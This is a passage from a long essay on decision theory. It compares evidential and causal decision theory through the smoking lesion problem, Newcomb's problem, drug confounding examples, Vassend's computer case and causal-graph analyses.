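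The argument also covers the second route. Suppose the lesion makes people believe that smoking calms the nerves. If we replace "crave" with "believe" in the table, all the numbers stay the same, and someone who knows she has this belief already has the bad news. However, an agent who learns that a lesion often causes this belief has a reason to doubt it, and she may conclude that smoking wouldn't calm her. EDT and CDT would both use her corrected belief, so they would still agree. But a critic who relies on this route must make sure that she would still benefit from smoking after correcting her belief, because otherwise it isn't irrational for her to refrain.

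In his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells also assumed that a common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning that the effects are uncorrelated once we fix whether the cause is present. The lesion meets this condition, since carriers who smoke get cancer no more often than carriers who don't. The condition fails when a cue ball hits two balls at an angle that pockets either both or neither, because even once we know it hit them, the path of one ball is still evidence about the path of the other. Eells and Sober's *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986) defends EDT using claims about rational deliberation, without any assumption about how causes are related to their effects. One of these claims, about people who decide to do one thing and end up doing another, matters when the lesion can override a decision.

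### Agents who don't fully know their own desires

The standard objection is to Eells's second premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis and John Pollock both argue that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose on the basis of them, and that a decision theory should give these agents good advice too. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, grants that people can learn a lot about themselves by watching themselves deliberate, but denies that a rational agent must have all the self-knowledge Eells requires.

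The table shows how sure of the craving she would need to be. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that what she feels is the craving, and she applies the population's figures to herself. If she smoked, she would become almost certain that it was the craving, and would put her chance of having the lesion at about 42%. If she abstained, she would be less sure, and would put it at about 30%. That difference is worth $123,000, so EDT recommends abstaining. EDT would recommend smoking only if she were about 99.94% sure of the craving.

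Few people know their own desires that well, but the requirement is strict only because cancer matters much more than smoking in this example. If escaping the harm were worth $5,000, being 90% sure would be enough. The tickle defence is therefore weakest in the cases that EDT's critics prefer, where a small pleasure is a sign of a terrible disease.

Paul Horwich noticed a different gap. An agent might know exactly what she believes and wants, but not how these produce her choices. In particular, if she doubts that she chooses by maximising expected utility, her choice could still give her new evidence. Eells answered with a version of the defence in which the agent learns about herself as she deliberates. As Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes it, she calculates expected utilities and begins to incline towards one act. She then treats that inclination as evidence and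 recalculates, repeating this until nothing changes. Eells claimed that by the end, her acts would no longer be evidence about anything she believed they couldn't influence.

Brian Skyrms found that this process can stop in the wrong place, as Huttegger explains using Newcomb's problem. At first the agent is undecided, and taking one box would be strong evidence that it contains the million, so she leans towards taking one box. As she becomes surer of doing so, her act gives her less new evidence, and the chance of the million if she takes one box gets closer to the chance if she takes both. When the two chances differ by a tenth of a percentage point, the higher chance of the million is worth $1,000, the same as the money in the transparent box. If she became any surer of taking one box, taking both would look better and she would lean back towards it. So she ends up almost certain that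 she will take one box, although CDT recommends taking both. She ends up certain of taking both only if she begins nearly certain of it.

Huttegger drops one assumption that Skyrms, Eells and the evidentialist Richard Jeffrey all made about deliberation, and constructs models in which an evidential agent ends up taking both boxes. On his account, EDT and CDT still conflict when the agent suspects that what she does may not follow from her deliberation.

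### A lesion that overrides the decision

The lesion could cause smoking directly, by overriding a carrier's decision. She might have no craving and no odd beliefs, decide not to smoke, and then find herself lighting a cigarette. If this happened to every carrier every time, a carrier's decision would make no difference to whether she smoked, and neither theory would be useful to her. EDT and CDT can disagree here only if the lesion overrides some decisions but not others.

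Suppose that 10% of carriers who decide to abstain smoke anyway, that everyone else does what they decide, and that the lesion has no other influence on smoking. An agent knows her beliefs and desires perfectly but hasn't decided yet, and she thinks she is equally likely to decide either way. Her chance of having the lesion is about 22% if she smokes and about 18% if she abstains. The difference is worth about $31,000, so under EDT she should abstain. The tickle defence fails here because the lesion doesn't influence smoking through her beliefs or desires.

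An evidentialist could reply that the agent should evaluate decisions, not bodily movements. Carriers are no more likely than others to decide to smoke, so deciding to smoke is no evidence that she is a carrier, and EDT favors it by $980. (The remaining $20 is the pleasure she can expect from smoking by accident if she decides to abstain.) The reply works for this example, but it changes what counts as an option. Armendt points out that Eells's argument shows at most that an agent's choices provide no evidence about the common cause. To get the same result for her acts, Eells needs a further premise about slips between choosing and acting.

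Eells and Sober allow that a rational agent may slip, but require her to believe that the direction of a slip is random with respect to the outcome. The slips in the lesion example don't meet this requirement, since only carriers slip and they always slip towards smoking. Eells and Sober say that someone who thinks her act will match the correlation whatever she decides shouldn't regard her problem as one for rational choice. If she thinks this is only partly so, they hold that standards of rational choice apply to her problem only to some degree, and that EDT goes wrong only to the extent that those standards don't apply. Armendt doubts that the standards apply in degrees. Even if they do, he says, EDT still fails in problems where they apply to a considerable degree. The lesion example supports him, because a carrier who decides to abstain succeeds nine times out of ten and so plainly has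 a decision to make.

Armendt takes a similar case from Bas van Fraassen, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both inform. The prisoners think alike, so each expects the other's choice to match his own. Each also believes that he might fail to carry out his choice, and that if he fails, the other probably will too. A prisoner who knows his own mind may have learned all he can about the other's choice, but he has learned nothing about whether either of them will fail to carry it out, so EDT recommends silence. Sobel finds the story implausible. A truck or a stroke might stop one prisoner from informing as he had decided to, but it would be odd if the same thing happened to the other prisoner whenever it happened to him.

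Outside influence can also affect the choice itself. Armendt imagines an otherwise rational agent who believes that space aliens influence her choice in a random 1% of her decisions, and that she can't detect this beforehand. She therefore can't accept Eells's first premise about any particular decision, even one the aliens don't influence. It would be strange to say that such a small doubt leaves decision theory with no advice for her.

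The "Popcorn Problem", which Sobel uses against Eells, has a more ordinary hidden influence. A man in a cinema would love some popcorn, but he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so he has decided not to go for any. He believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too quickly for anyone to notice consciously, when there is popcorn and only then. He thinks he is very suggestible and will change his mind if and only if the signal makes him. Going would therefore be an almost certain sign of popcorn, so EDT recommends it. CDT recommends staying in his seat, because there is almost certainly no popcorn and it would be very bad to go and find none.

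Recalculating doesn't help him, because as he becomes surer that he will go, he also becomes surer that there is popcorn. He ends up nearly certain of the popcorn whether he goes or not, just as Eells's defence requires, but he reached this belief merely by thinking about what to do. In the smoking lesion case this error is harmless, because smoking is better by $1,000 whatever the chance of the lesion. But whether he should go for popcorn depends on the chance that there is some, so an error about that chance can lead to the wrong act.

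An evidentialist might reply that if the man goes because EDT recommends it, he should no longer believe that only the signal could have made him go. The case would then no longer be a problem for EDT, but this reply assumes that he knows how he makes his decisions.

### A lesion that changes the decision rule

On the fourth route, the agent lacks that knowledge because there is no craving to notice. Everyone has the same beliefs about smoking and would enjoy it, but people with the lesion tend to decide as CDT recommends, and people without it tend to decide as EDT recommends. This case combines the two forms of the common-cause objection, because the lesion causes the decision procedure and, through it, the act. Neal notes that Nozick discussed a case of this kind in 1969, apparently finding it as plausible as the other medical cases. Eells and Ahmed dismiss it as impossible.

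Ahmed's argument, from his 2014 book, can be set out like this:

1. In a realistic case, the lesion makes people smoke more whether or not they know that smoking is a sign of it.
2. EDT and CDT give the same advice to people who don't know this.
3. So changing the rule that these people follow wouldn't make them smoke more.
4. So the lesion must work by some route other than the decision rule.

Ahmed calls it absurd to think that a lesion could cause smoking by promoting a rule. Neal replies that the reasoning is correct for the population Ahmed has in mind, where some people are unaware of the correlation or don't know that it isn't causal. But we can just as easily imagine a population in which everyone knows the facts.

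Neal tells a story about how such a population could come about. At one time everyone believed that smokers got cancer more often, but that smoking didn't cause it. The belief was false, since smoking and cancer were not correlated. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer, so some people smoked and others refrained. Later, researchers established that smokers had since become more likely to get cancer. They also ran a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or not and enforced the assignment, and the two groups had the same cancer rate. Interviews showed that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires about smoking. All of this is now common knowledge.

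The only explanation left seems to be a common cause that affects both the rules people use and their risk of cancer. Before people held the false belief, both rules led to the same choice about smoking. Afterwards, people whose rule ignored non-causal correlations kept smoking, and they were more likely to have the lesion, so the belief helped to make itself true. Neal admits that the story is implausible, but he thinks it is not much less plausible than the usual smoking lesion story.

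Ahmed could respond that he was talking about realistic cases. That would save his argument, but it wouldn't protect EDT from a merely possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that decision theory should deal with all possible decision problems, not only realistic ones. Neal also finds it odd that Ahmed rejects this route from the common cause to the choice, since Ahmed argues in discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma that a common cause of how people deliberate can undermine the tickle defence.

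Eells rejects the fourth route for a different reason. He assumes that the agent is rational, and holds that for a rational agent with given beliefs and desires, the common cause makes no difference to which decision rule she uses. Neal answers that this requires everyone involved to have worked out which theory is correct and made no mistakes, and that trying to be rational wouldn't be enough. The debate over Newcomb's problem shows that people can think carefully about decision theory for decades and still get it wrong, whichever side is right. And if perfect rationality did remove the disagreement between EDT and CDT, we would need to look at a different version of the problem.

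### Someone who is unsure which rule she follows

Even if the fourth route is possible, it gives a counterexample to EDT only if EDT gives bad advice in that case. We can reuse the population from the earlier test, replacing "theory T" with "the causal rule". Suppose that everyone who follows this rule smokes and everyone else abstains. Then 43% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 3.4% of abstainers, so EDT appears to recommend abstaining.

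But if she is certain that she follows the evidential rule, smoking would give her no new evidence about whether she has the lesion, and EDT recommends smoking. The tickle defence therefore works for rules as well as desires, provided she knows which rule she follows. It fails if she has even a very small doubt. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that she follows the causal rule. In this population only people who follow that rule smoke, so if she smoked, she would have to conclude that she follows it and that her chance of having the lesion is 43%. EDT would then advise her to abstain.

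Some people who think of decision theories as algorithms object that an agent like this makes no sense. They see it as what programmers call a type error, where an operation is applied to the wrong kind of thing. EDT is a function that takes beliefs, desires and options and returns a choice. A lesion could change the beliefs and desires that go into the function, but if it changed the function itself, the result would no longer be EDT. On this view, asking what EDT does "with the lesion" is like asking what 2 + 3 equals when addition has a tendency to multiply. The behaviour of a procedure with a built-in disposition to smoke therefore can't count against EDT.

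The objection does show that we need to say what the lesion changes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model for FDT, for example, the lesion selects a decision function but changes only what the agent wants, so it takes the first route.

But a person can be unsure of her own rule without any type error. People often don't know how they make up their minds, and someone can defend EDT for years and then find herself taking both boxes. A decision theory only has to specify which act is rational given her beliefs. It doesn't have to be the procedure that produces her act, as the objection assumes. Her beliefs can include doubts about how she decides, and EDT can use those doubts in the same way as her doubts about whether she has a craving. So although it is confused to ask what EDT would do with the lesion, EDT can still recommend an act to someone who doesn't know which rule she follows, and in this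 case it recommends abstaining.

### Whether to smoke, and whether to pay for a test

Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. He asks us to imagine noticing that people we consider rational get cancer more often than people we consider irrational. There could be an ordinary explanation, such as a gene that affects both thinking and health. We wouldn't expect to avoid cancer by deliberately doing things that seemed irrational, and it isn't obvious that anyone could coherently try. Similarly, someone who thinks it rational to smoke may learn from her decision that she probably has the lesion. Since she knows that smoking didn't cause it, this is no reason to change her mind.

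In the ordinary smoking lesion, a smoker who gets cancer has a good answer to "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?": she has the lesion through no fault of her own. Neal thinks this answer is just as good when the lesion affects her decision rule. He is less sure that she can then tell the non-smokers that they could have done better. By her standards, most people without the lesion can't reason clearly about such choices, so they could have done better only by an unusual effort.

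Neal accepts that these are intuitive judgements and that an evidentialist might prefer to abstain, but he asks how she would explain away the intuition that one should smoke when the lesion works through desire. She can reply fairly convincingly that smoking gives her no new evidence about the lesion when she feels the craving, but a lot when she is unsure of her rule. This difference matters under EDT. Someone who shares Neal's intuition about both cases has a reason to reject EDT, but the evidentialist isn't inconsistent.

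His other argument is about buying information. Suppose that before deciding, the agent can pay $100 to find out whether she has the lesion, and that she doesn't care about knowing this for its own sake. According to CDT, the test is a waste of money because she should smoke whatever the result. After the test, EDT also recommends smoking whatever the result, since smoking would then give her no more evidence about the lesion. But without the test, EDT recommends abstaining. For $100, the test would let her enjoy a $1,000 pleasure without any further bad news. So EDT seems to recommend paying for the test and then smoking regardless of the result, which Neal considers clearly irrational.

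Whether EDT really recommends this depends on what paying for the test would tell her about herself. Before the result comes in, her options are worth:

| Option | Chance of the lesion | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke without the test | 43% | $571,000 |
| Abstain without the test | 3.4% | $956,200 |
| Pay, then smoke, if payers are like abstainers | 3.4% | $957,100 |
| Pay, then smoke, if payers are like the whole population | 20% | $794,900 |

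EDT recommends paying for the test only if paying is almost as good a sign as abstaining that she doesn't have the lesion. There is some reason to think so, because people who consistently follow CDT would never pay, so paying would suggest that she follows EDT. But if even one payer in 400 followed CDT and bought the test out of curiosity, payers would have the lesion slightly more often than abstainers, and EDT would recommend abstaining without the test. Neal's conclusion therefore depends on an extra assumption about who pays.

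Neal reports that Pollock had already made a similar argument about a version of Newcomb's problem with a gene in place of the prediction. A test reveals which variant of the gene you have, and so whether the box is full. In one version the test is free, and in another it costs $500. Pollock claims that once you know the result, it is uncontroversially rational to take both boxes, whichever variant you have. He concludes that you should take both boxes without the test, and that you shouldn't pay for it. His argument relies on the sure-thing principle: if you would prefer one option to another whatever you learned, you should prefer it before you learn anything.

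Ahmed rejects the inference, saying that you face different problems before and after the test. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box before the test but not afterwards, so different choices can be rational at the two times. Assuming that this change matters only if you also learn something about what your act causes would beg the question against EDT. This answer is consistent, and an evidentialist could also use it to defend paying for the test in Neal's case. She would then have to accept that it can be rational to buy information even though she will do the same thing whatever she learns. In Wells's coin game, she also has to accept paying to avoid free information.

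## Whether statistics about other people apply to your own choice

An agent in the smoking lesion problem usually learns about the lesion from statistics, for example a survey that finds it in 43% of smokers and 3.4% of abstainers. But EDT uses her own probability of having the lesion if she smokes, and that matches the survey only if she can treat herself as typical of the people who made the same choice. Her reference class is the group whose statistics she takes as a guide to her own case. Defenders of EDT often say that its critics have picked the wrong reference class.

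### The reply that the correlation will vanish

In online discussions of decision theory, the reply usually goes something like this:

1. The people in the survey didn't choose by EDT. They smoked because they felt like it.
2. Smoking is correlated with the lesion because the lesion influenced how those people chose.
3. Someone who follows EDT chooses in a different way, so her smoking would be no sign of the lesion.
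4. So EDT doesn't tell her to abstain.

On this view, an agent who copies her probabilities from the survey, as critics have her do, commits a selection error. Someone who smokes after working out that EDT recommends it isn't a random draw from all smokers. Similarly, in Schwarz's first-class example, a traveller who knows her bank balance won't conclude from buying an expensive ticket that she is rich, so EDT doesn't recommend buying one.

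Supporters of the reply also ask what would happen if everyone followed EDT. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, nobody knows who, and everyone has the same desires and information. If they all rely on the old survey, they all abstain, so the smokers in the survey must have been people unlike them. Now suppose they use only each other as a reference class. Nobody smokes on purpose, but a few people smoke by accident, and carriers do so no more often than others. So 20% of these smokers have the lesion, the same share as among everyone else, and EDT recommends smoking. Once everyone smokes, the figure is still 20%, so the recommendation doesn't change. EDT therefore recommends abstaining only while people use statistics about others who decide differently.

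The third step is the weak one. The lesion could still influence people who choose in a different way from those surveyed. It might give followers of EDT a craving they can't identify, or make them fail to do what EDT recommends. A critic can even stipulate that everyone in the survey followed EDT. But the critic then has to explain why some of them smoked and others didn't, since people with the same theory, beliefs, desires and self-control would all have done the same thing.

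Evidentialists also have a reason not to rely too heavily on the reply. If everyone who has played Newcomb's game so far chose on a whim, a follower of EDT could say that the predictor's 99% record is no evidence of how well he predicts people like her. She would then lose her reason for taking one box. To keep it, she needs grounds for thinking that he can predict decisions made her way as well as he predicts other people's. His record alone doesn't provide them, though the problem's description may, for example by stating that he examines each player's brain.

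### Drunk people and cliffs

Critics of EDT say that the reply proves too much. Suppose that everyone who ever fell off a cliff was drunk. A sober follower of EDT could observe that all the data on falling come from people who weren't using EDT, and conclude that a fall might not hurt her. If she can set aside the survey of smokers because those people decided differently, it seems she can set aside the data on cliffs for the same reason.

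The obvious answer is that drunkenness may explain why people fall, but it doesn't explain why falls kill them. That is correct, but it is a claim about causes, and the critics doubt that EDT has any way to use it. To press the point, they compare two causal graphs:

- Drunk → Fall → Death
- Smoke ← Lesion → Cancer

The same statistics can fit both. Here are invented figures for 1,000 people:

| | Fall / lesion | No fall / no lesion |
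|---|---|---|
| Drunk / smoker | 160 | 40 |
| Sober / abstainer | 40 | 760 |

Suppose also that 99% of the people in the first column die and 1% of those in the second. In the cliff story, 80% of drunk people fall and 5% of sober people do. In the lesion story, 80% of people with the lesion smoke and 5% of people without it do. These figures are conveniently symmetrical, but any set of figures that fits the first graph also fits the second. Let x be drinking or smoking, m the fall or the lesion, and y death. Then:

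P(x) × P(m | x) × P(y | m) = P(m) × P(x | m) × P(y | m)

The left side factors the joint probability according to the first graph, and the right side according to the second. The two sides are equal because the first two terms on each side multiply to the joint probability of x and m. Both graphs imply only that m screens off x from y, so we could not distinguish them with a larger survey of the same kind.

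In both stories, 79.4% of the people in the top row die, compared with 5.9% in the bottom row. An agent who adopted these figures as her own probabilities would avoid drinking near cliffs, which is sensible, and would also avoid smoking.

We can use the arrows to predict what would happen if people began choosing for different reasons. Suppose everyone tosses a coin to decide whether to drink. Drinkers still fall 80% of the time, so 79.4% of them die, and 5.9% of those who stay sober still die. Now suppose everyone tosses a coin to decide whether to smoke. The lesion is then present in 20% of both smokers and non-smokers, and 20.6% of each group die. Alcohol affects a person's balance whatever her reason for drinking, but smokers had the lesion so often only because of what led them to smoke.

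So the reply gives a reasonable answer about smoking but a poor reason for it. "I use EDT and they didn't" is equally true in both stories. The stories differ because a new way of deciding can remove the lesion's influence on smoking but not alcohol's influence on falling. A causal decision theorist has this information in her graph. An evidentialist may have it too, since she knows things about the world that aren't in the table, such as how gravity works. The question is whether she can use this information and still be following EDT.

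### A drug that seems to kill people

Doctors face this problem whenever they give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of 2,000 patients are severe cases. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones:

| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 patients, 360 deaths (40%) | 100 patients, 60 deaths (60%) |
| Mild | 100 patients, 5 deaths (5%) | 900 patients, 90 deaths (10%) |
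| Everyone | 1,000 patients, 365 deaths (36.5%) | 1,000 patients, 150 deaths (15%) |

Patients who take the drug die more than twice as often, although it lowers the risk for severe and mild cases alike. Severity is a confounder here, a common cause of treatment and death. If nothing else confounds the figures, we can find the drug's effect by giving each group its share of the whole population:

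- if everyone takes the drug: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%
- if nobody takes it: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

A doctor has to decide whether to prescribe the drug to a new patient. If she can see how severe the case is, she compares the death rates in the row for that severity, and EDT and CDT both recommend the drug. Suppose she can't tell, and has no other clues. A crude evidential calculation would favor withholding the drug, because the death rate was 36.5% among treated patients and 15% among untreated ones. But the doctors in the data knew how sick their patients were, so their prescriptions were evidence of severity, whereas her choice wouldn't be, because she doesn't know. Whichever option she chooses, she should think there is a 50% chance that the case is severe. That makes the risk of death 22.5% with the drug and 35% without it, so EDT recommends the drug.

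In this case, the reply that other people decided differently works, because we can name the difference and show how it changes the probabilities. The doctor still relies on the old data for the death rates within each row. If she also set those aside because the other doctors weren't using EDT, she would be making the same mistake as the sober person on the cliff.

Averaging over the rows isn't always correct, however. Keep every number in the table, but suppose that the rows record whether a patient developed a blood clot after the doctor's decision. The two graphs are then:

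- severity: drug ← severity → death, and drug → death
- clots: drug → clot → death, and drug → death

In the second graph, the drug causes the chance of a clot to rise from 10% to 90% and the risk of death to rise from 15% to 36.5%. A doctor who averaged over the rows would prescribe it, and more patients would die. She can't determine from the table which graph is right.

Critics conclude that an evidentialist can't just "condition on the confounders", because she needs causal knowledge to recognise them. Some defenders answer that a decision theory takes probabilities as its input, and that working them out from data is a job for statistics. If some of the patient records turned out to be for hamsters, for example, anyone would leave them out when estimating probabilities for human patients, and EDT allows that.

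Other defenders say that if nobody recorded severity, there is simply no right answer to be had. That concedes too much, since statisticians can sometimes find a drug's effect without observing the confounder. Suppose that chance determines who gets a first dose. Doctors then do a blood test, and decide on a second dose using only the test result and whether the patient had the first. Unrecorded severity influences both the test result and death. For a first dose a and a second dose b, each of which can be "yes" or "no", the risk is:

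P(death | do(a, b)) = Σ P(r | a) × P(death | a, r, b), summed over the possible test results r

Severity doesn't appear in the formula because the first dose was random and the second depended only on recorded facts. The graph shows that the first dose affects the test result, so the formula weights each result by how often it follows that first dose, not by how common it is among all patients.

### The case that EDT can recover the answer

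Paul Christiano argues in *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* that EDT can do all this without a separate concept of causation. Applied to the doctor, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Draw a causal graph that includes her decision and everything that feeds into it.
2. Suppose that her beliefs contain all the statistical independences that the graph implies.
3. Suppose that she conditions on all the inputs to her decision, which include her observations and the relevant facts about herself.
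4. Given those inputs, her decision carries no further news about anything upstream of it, so any remaining correlation with the patient's death runs forward along the arrows.
5. So conditioning on her decision gives the same probabilities as intervening on it.

This explains how she can tell severity from clots. If the rows record severity, she thinks a severe case is equally likely whether or not she prescribes the drug. If they record clots, she thinks a clot is much more likely if she prescribes it. Both are beliefs about her own case, and she can state them without mentioning causes. A → B → C and A ← B ← C represent the same statistical beliefs, as one reader of Christiano's post objected, but they stop being equivalent once we add the decision that sets A. The decision is then correlated with B and C in the first graph but not in the second.

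Another reader asked where an evidentialist gets the graph. On Christiano's account she doesn't need one, since for her the statistical relationships are all there is to causality, at least for making decisions. But she does need beliefs about how her decision is related to everything else. A table of other people's results doesn't contain these, so she has to get them from other evidence, such as randomised trials or the fact that the illness was severe before she saw the patient. A causal decision theorist also needs evidence beyond the table.

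The third step is the most vulnerable because, as with the tickle defence, an agent can't condition on an input she is unaware of. Suppose the doctor suspects that a patient's pallor affects her decisions without her noticing, so that 65% of the patients she treats are severe cases, compared with 35% of those she doesn't. Her probability of the patient's death is then 27.75% if she prescribes the drug and 27.5% if she doesn't. Under EDT, she should withhold a drug that she knows would help the patient whether the case is severe or mild, while under CDT she should prescribe it.

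She might avoid the problem by deciding in advance to treat everyone, because the choice of a policy can't depend on one patient's pallor. But if she has no policy and must decide now, EDT gives her bad advice, even though her lack of self-knowledge is very ordinary. Christiano accepts that the two theories agree only if the agent conditions on the relevant facts about her situation. He also expects them to disagree when her decision is correlated with something through a non-physical route, as when an identical agent faces the same choice.

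### Vassend's argument from doing nothing

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that conditioning on confounders can't reproduce everything that CDT does, even in cases with no suspicious common cause. Your computer works well but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. It seems clear that you should leave it alone, because:

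- leaving it alone won't change the probability that it works
- trying to repair it will lower that probability

You can reach this conclusion without knowing any exact probabilities. But Vassend argues that on EDT the two claims contradict each other. EDT represents an act's influence by comparing the probability of an outcome given the act with its unconditional probability, and the unconditional probability is an average over the acts:

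P(works) = P(works | leave) × P(leave) + P(works | repair) × P(repair)

If trying to repair the computer lowers the probability that it works, then P(works), which is a weighted average of P(works | try) and P(works | leave), is below P(works | leave). Leaving the computer alone therefore raises the probability, contrary to the first claim. Holding a confounder fixed wouldn't help, because the same equation applies for each value of the confounder.

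Vassend says that the agent needn't assign probabilities to her own acts, but that some assignment must fit her other beliefs. But the two claims are consistent with each other if she is certain that she will leave the computer alone, because the repair then has no weight in the average. His proof fails in this case because it multiplies a strict inequality by the probability of each act without allowing for a probability of zero. The result therefore holds only for someone who thinks she might attempt the repair, though that includes most people who are still deciding.

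In Vassend's formulation of CDT, the agent has one probability distribution for the undisturbed system and another for each intervention. If she leaves the computer alone, she keeps the original distribution. Both claims can then be true, no matter how likely she is to meddle.

Vassend concedes that EDT can still recommend the right act. An evidentialist can say that the computer is more likely to work if she leaves it alone than if she tries to repair it. He objects that she then can't base her unconditional probability on the computer's record. If it has frozen about once every three weeks, it seems natural to give it a 2/3 chance of getting through next week. But if she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will try to repair it, which would reduce its chances to 1/3, say, her unconditional probability has to be about 63%. Vassend finds it strange that she must consider her own future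 acts before she can estimate whether the computer will work.

This is less strange given that the 2/3 comes from weeks in which nobody tried to repair the computer. The record is therefore a guide to weeks in which nobody tries. Someone who might try to repair it next week should be less than 2/3 confident that it will work. The evidentialist can use the record for P(works | leave), which is the number that matters for her decision.

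A heating system can illustrate Vassend's other example, which is abstract. Warm and cold days are equally common, and a room is comfortable only if the heating is on when it's cold and off when it's warm. The system sets itself correctly 90% of the time. Without knowing the weather, you can force it on, force it off or leave it alone. The room has been comfortable on 90% of the days when the heating was on and 90% of the days when it was off. But if you force it either way, the setting no longer follows the weather, and the room will be comfortable only half the time.

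An evidentialist can get the right answer here too, by treating the three options as values of a variable and assigning a 50% chance of comfort to forcing the setting and a 90% chance to leaving it alone. Vassend replies that the evidentialist arrived at the 50% by causal reasoning. If EDT can use probabilities from any source, she could also take her probability of cancer given smoking from a calculation about interventions. EDT would then always recommend smoking, and the two theories would no longer disagree. So he thinks evidentialists need to explain which probabilities they are entitled to use.

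Under EDT, an agent should use the probability she would have, on all her evidence, if she learned that she was doing the act. This can differ from the probability given an intervention on the act. The doctor who suspects that pallor sways her would think a severe case more likely on finding herself prescribing the drug, and under EDT she must use that higher probability. This at least partly explains how EDT can use what we know about heating systems without turning into CDT. Vassend could still object that EDT doesn't explain why the best act is best, and he says that his target is this kind of inference more than EDT's verdicts. But neither the broken computer nor the heating system is a counterexample to EDT's advice.

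### When other people's results are a guide to yours

Survey frequencies aren't automatically an agent's own probabilities, but a defender can't dismiss them just because the people surveyed differ from the agent. To decide whether the frequencies apply, we can compare the agent with those people in three respects.

The people in the statistics should have had the same information as the agent. The earlier doctors' prescriptions were evidence of severity because those doctors knew how severe each case was. The new doctor doesn't know this, so her prescription isn't evidence of it. An agent may also know more than the people in the statistics did. If she has seen a test result, she should compare herself with people who had that result.

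Statistics about other people's choices may not apply to yours if you decide in a different way. A reader of Christiano's post gives the example of prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if a government adopts some policy. Suppose a market forecasts high unemployment if the government cuts taxes. The reason might be that the government would cut taxes only in a recession, and then the forecast is a poor guide for a voter deciding whether to support the cut. In the smoking lesion case, an agent can't dismiss the survey just because she follows EDT and the smokers surveyed didn't. She can dismiss it only if the lesion has no influence on her choice that she hasn't already taken into account.

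The mechanism that led from the act to the result in other people has to work the same way for her. Falls, for example, kill sober people for the same reason they kill drunk ones. The heating system's record fails this test because forcing the setting disconnects it from the weather, and that connection made the room comfortable.

A difference between you and the people in a statistic matters only if it affects the part of the process that produced the statistic. A sober person is less likely to fall off a cliff than a drunk one, so she can ignore the figures on how often drunk people fall. But she should still take seriously the figures on how often falls are fatal, because being sober doesn't make a fall less deadly.

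## Finding the difference in the causal graph

In both the lesion problem and Newcomb's problem, an act is correlated with a bad outcome that it doesn't cause. We can draw a graph of each problem, with separate nodes for the common cause, the decision procedure, the act and the outcome, to see what causes the correlation and where that cause acts.

### Three graphs

The lesion problem is closest to Newcomb's problem when the lesion affects the rule by which people decide, though Ahmed doubts that a lesion could realistically do this. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a 2015 LessWrong post by Caspar42, combines the two problems in a third. A study finds that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene and that people who take one box don't. Omega, as LessWrong writers call Newcomb's predictor, looks only at the player's DNA, not at how she thinks, and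 puts $1,000,000 in box B if she lacks the gene. She doesn't know whether she has it.

The graphs are:

- lesion: lesion → procedure → smoking, and lesion → cancer
- Newcomb's problem: upbringing → procedure → boxes taken, and procedure → prediction → contents of box B
- gene version: gene → procedure → boxes taken, and gene → contents of box B

In each problem, the act and the outcome together determine the payoff. The gene version has the same graph as the lesion problem, with an empty box in place of cancer and the extra $1,000 in place of the pleasure of smoking. In both, the common cause of the act and the outcome is upstream of the agent's decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the procedure is itself a common cause of the act and the outcome, because the predictor responds to it directly. The agent's upbringing also influences the prediction, but only through her procedure.

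### Assigning acts and assigning procedures

Suppose an experimenter makes randomly chosen people smoke or abstain, or take one box or both, regardless of what their procedures recommend. This cuts the arrow from procedure to act. No arrow leads from the act to cancer or to the contents of box B, so smoking and taking both boxes are worth $1,000 more than the alternatives in all three problems, and CDT uses the same calculation.

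Now suppose that the experimenter assigns procedures at random instead, perhaps by training people before the predictor examines them. This cuts the arrow into the procedure but leaves the arrows out of it. With a fifth of the population carrying the lesion, people have the same chance of escaping cancer whichever procedure they get:

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794

A procedure that smokes earns $795,000 on average, and one that abstains earns $794,000. If half the population carries each variant of the gene, a procedure that takes one box earns $500,000 on average in the gene version, and one that takes both earns $501,000. But Newcomb's predictor reads the procedure the experimenter assigned. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a one-boxing procedure earns $990,000 on average and a two-boxing procedure earns $11,000.

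The table compares these figures with what people earn if nobody interferes:

| | Nobody interferes | Acts assigned at random | Procedures assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion: smoke | $571,000 | $795,000 | $795,000 |
| Lesion: abstain | $956,000 | $794,000 | $794,000 |
| Newcomb: both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Newcomb: one box | $990,000 | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Gene: both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 | $501,000 |
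| Gene: one box | $990,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The lesion figures in the first column come from the population used earlier, in which 90% of carriers and 30% of non-carriers follow the rule that recommends smoking. For the gene version, I assume that 99% of people with the gene take both boxes and 99% of people without it take one. The middle column assumes that half the players in Newcomb's problem have procedures that recommend one-boxing, and that the predictor foresees what each player's procedure recommends but not what the experimenter makes the player do.

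Newcomb's problem is the only one of these cases in which assigning procedures gives a different result from assigning acts. This suggests testing any case of this kind by asking whether the harm would have changed if the agent's procedure had produced a different answer. Two-boxers would usually have found the million if their procedure had selected one box, but carriers of the lesion would still get cancer, and carriers of the heart-condition gene would still die at fifty.

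In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) similarly compares theories by imagining a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow one theory, for example through education, and who wants the highest average utility. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. The lesion problem can satisfy both conditions, even if the lesion influences which theory people hold, because the policy-maker overrides that influence.

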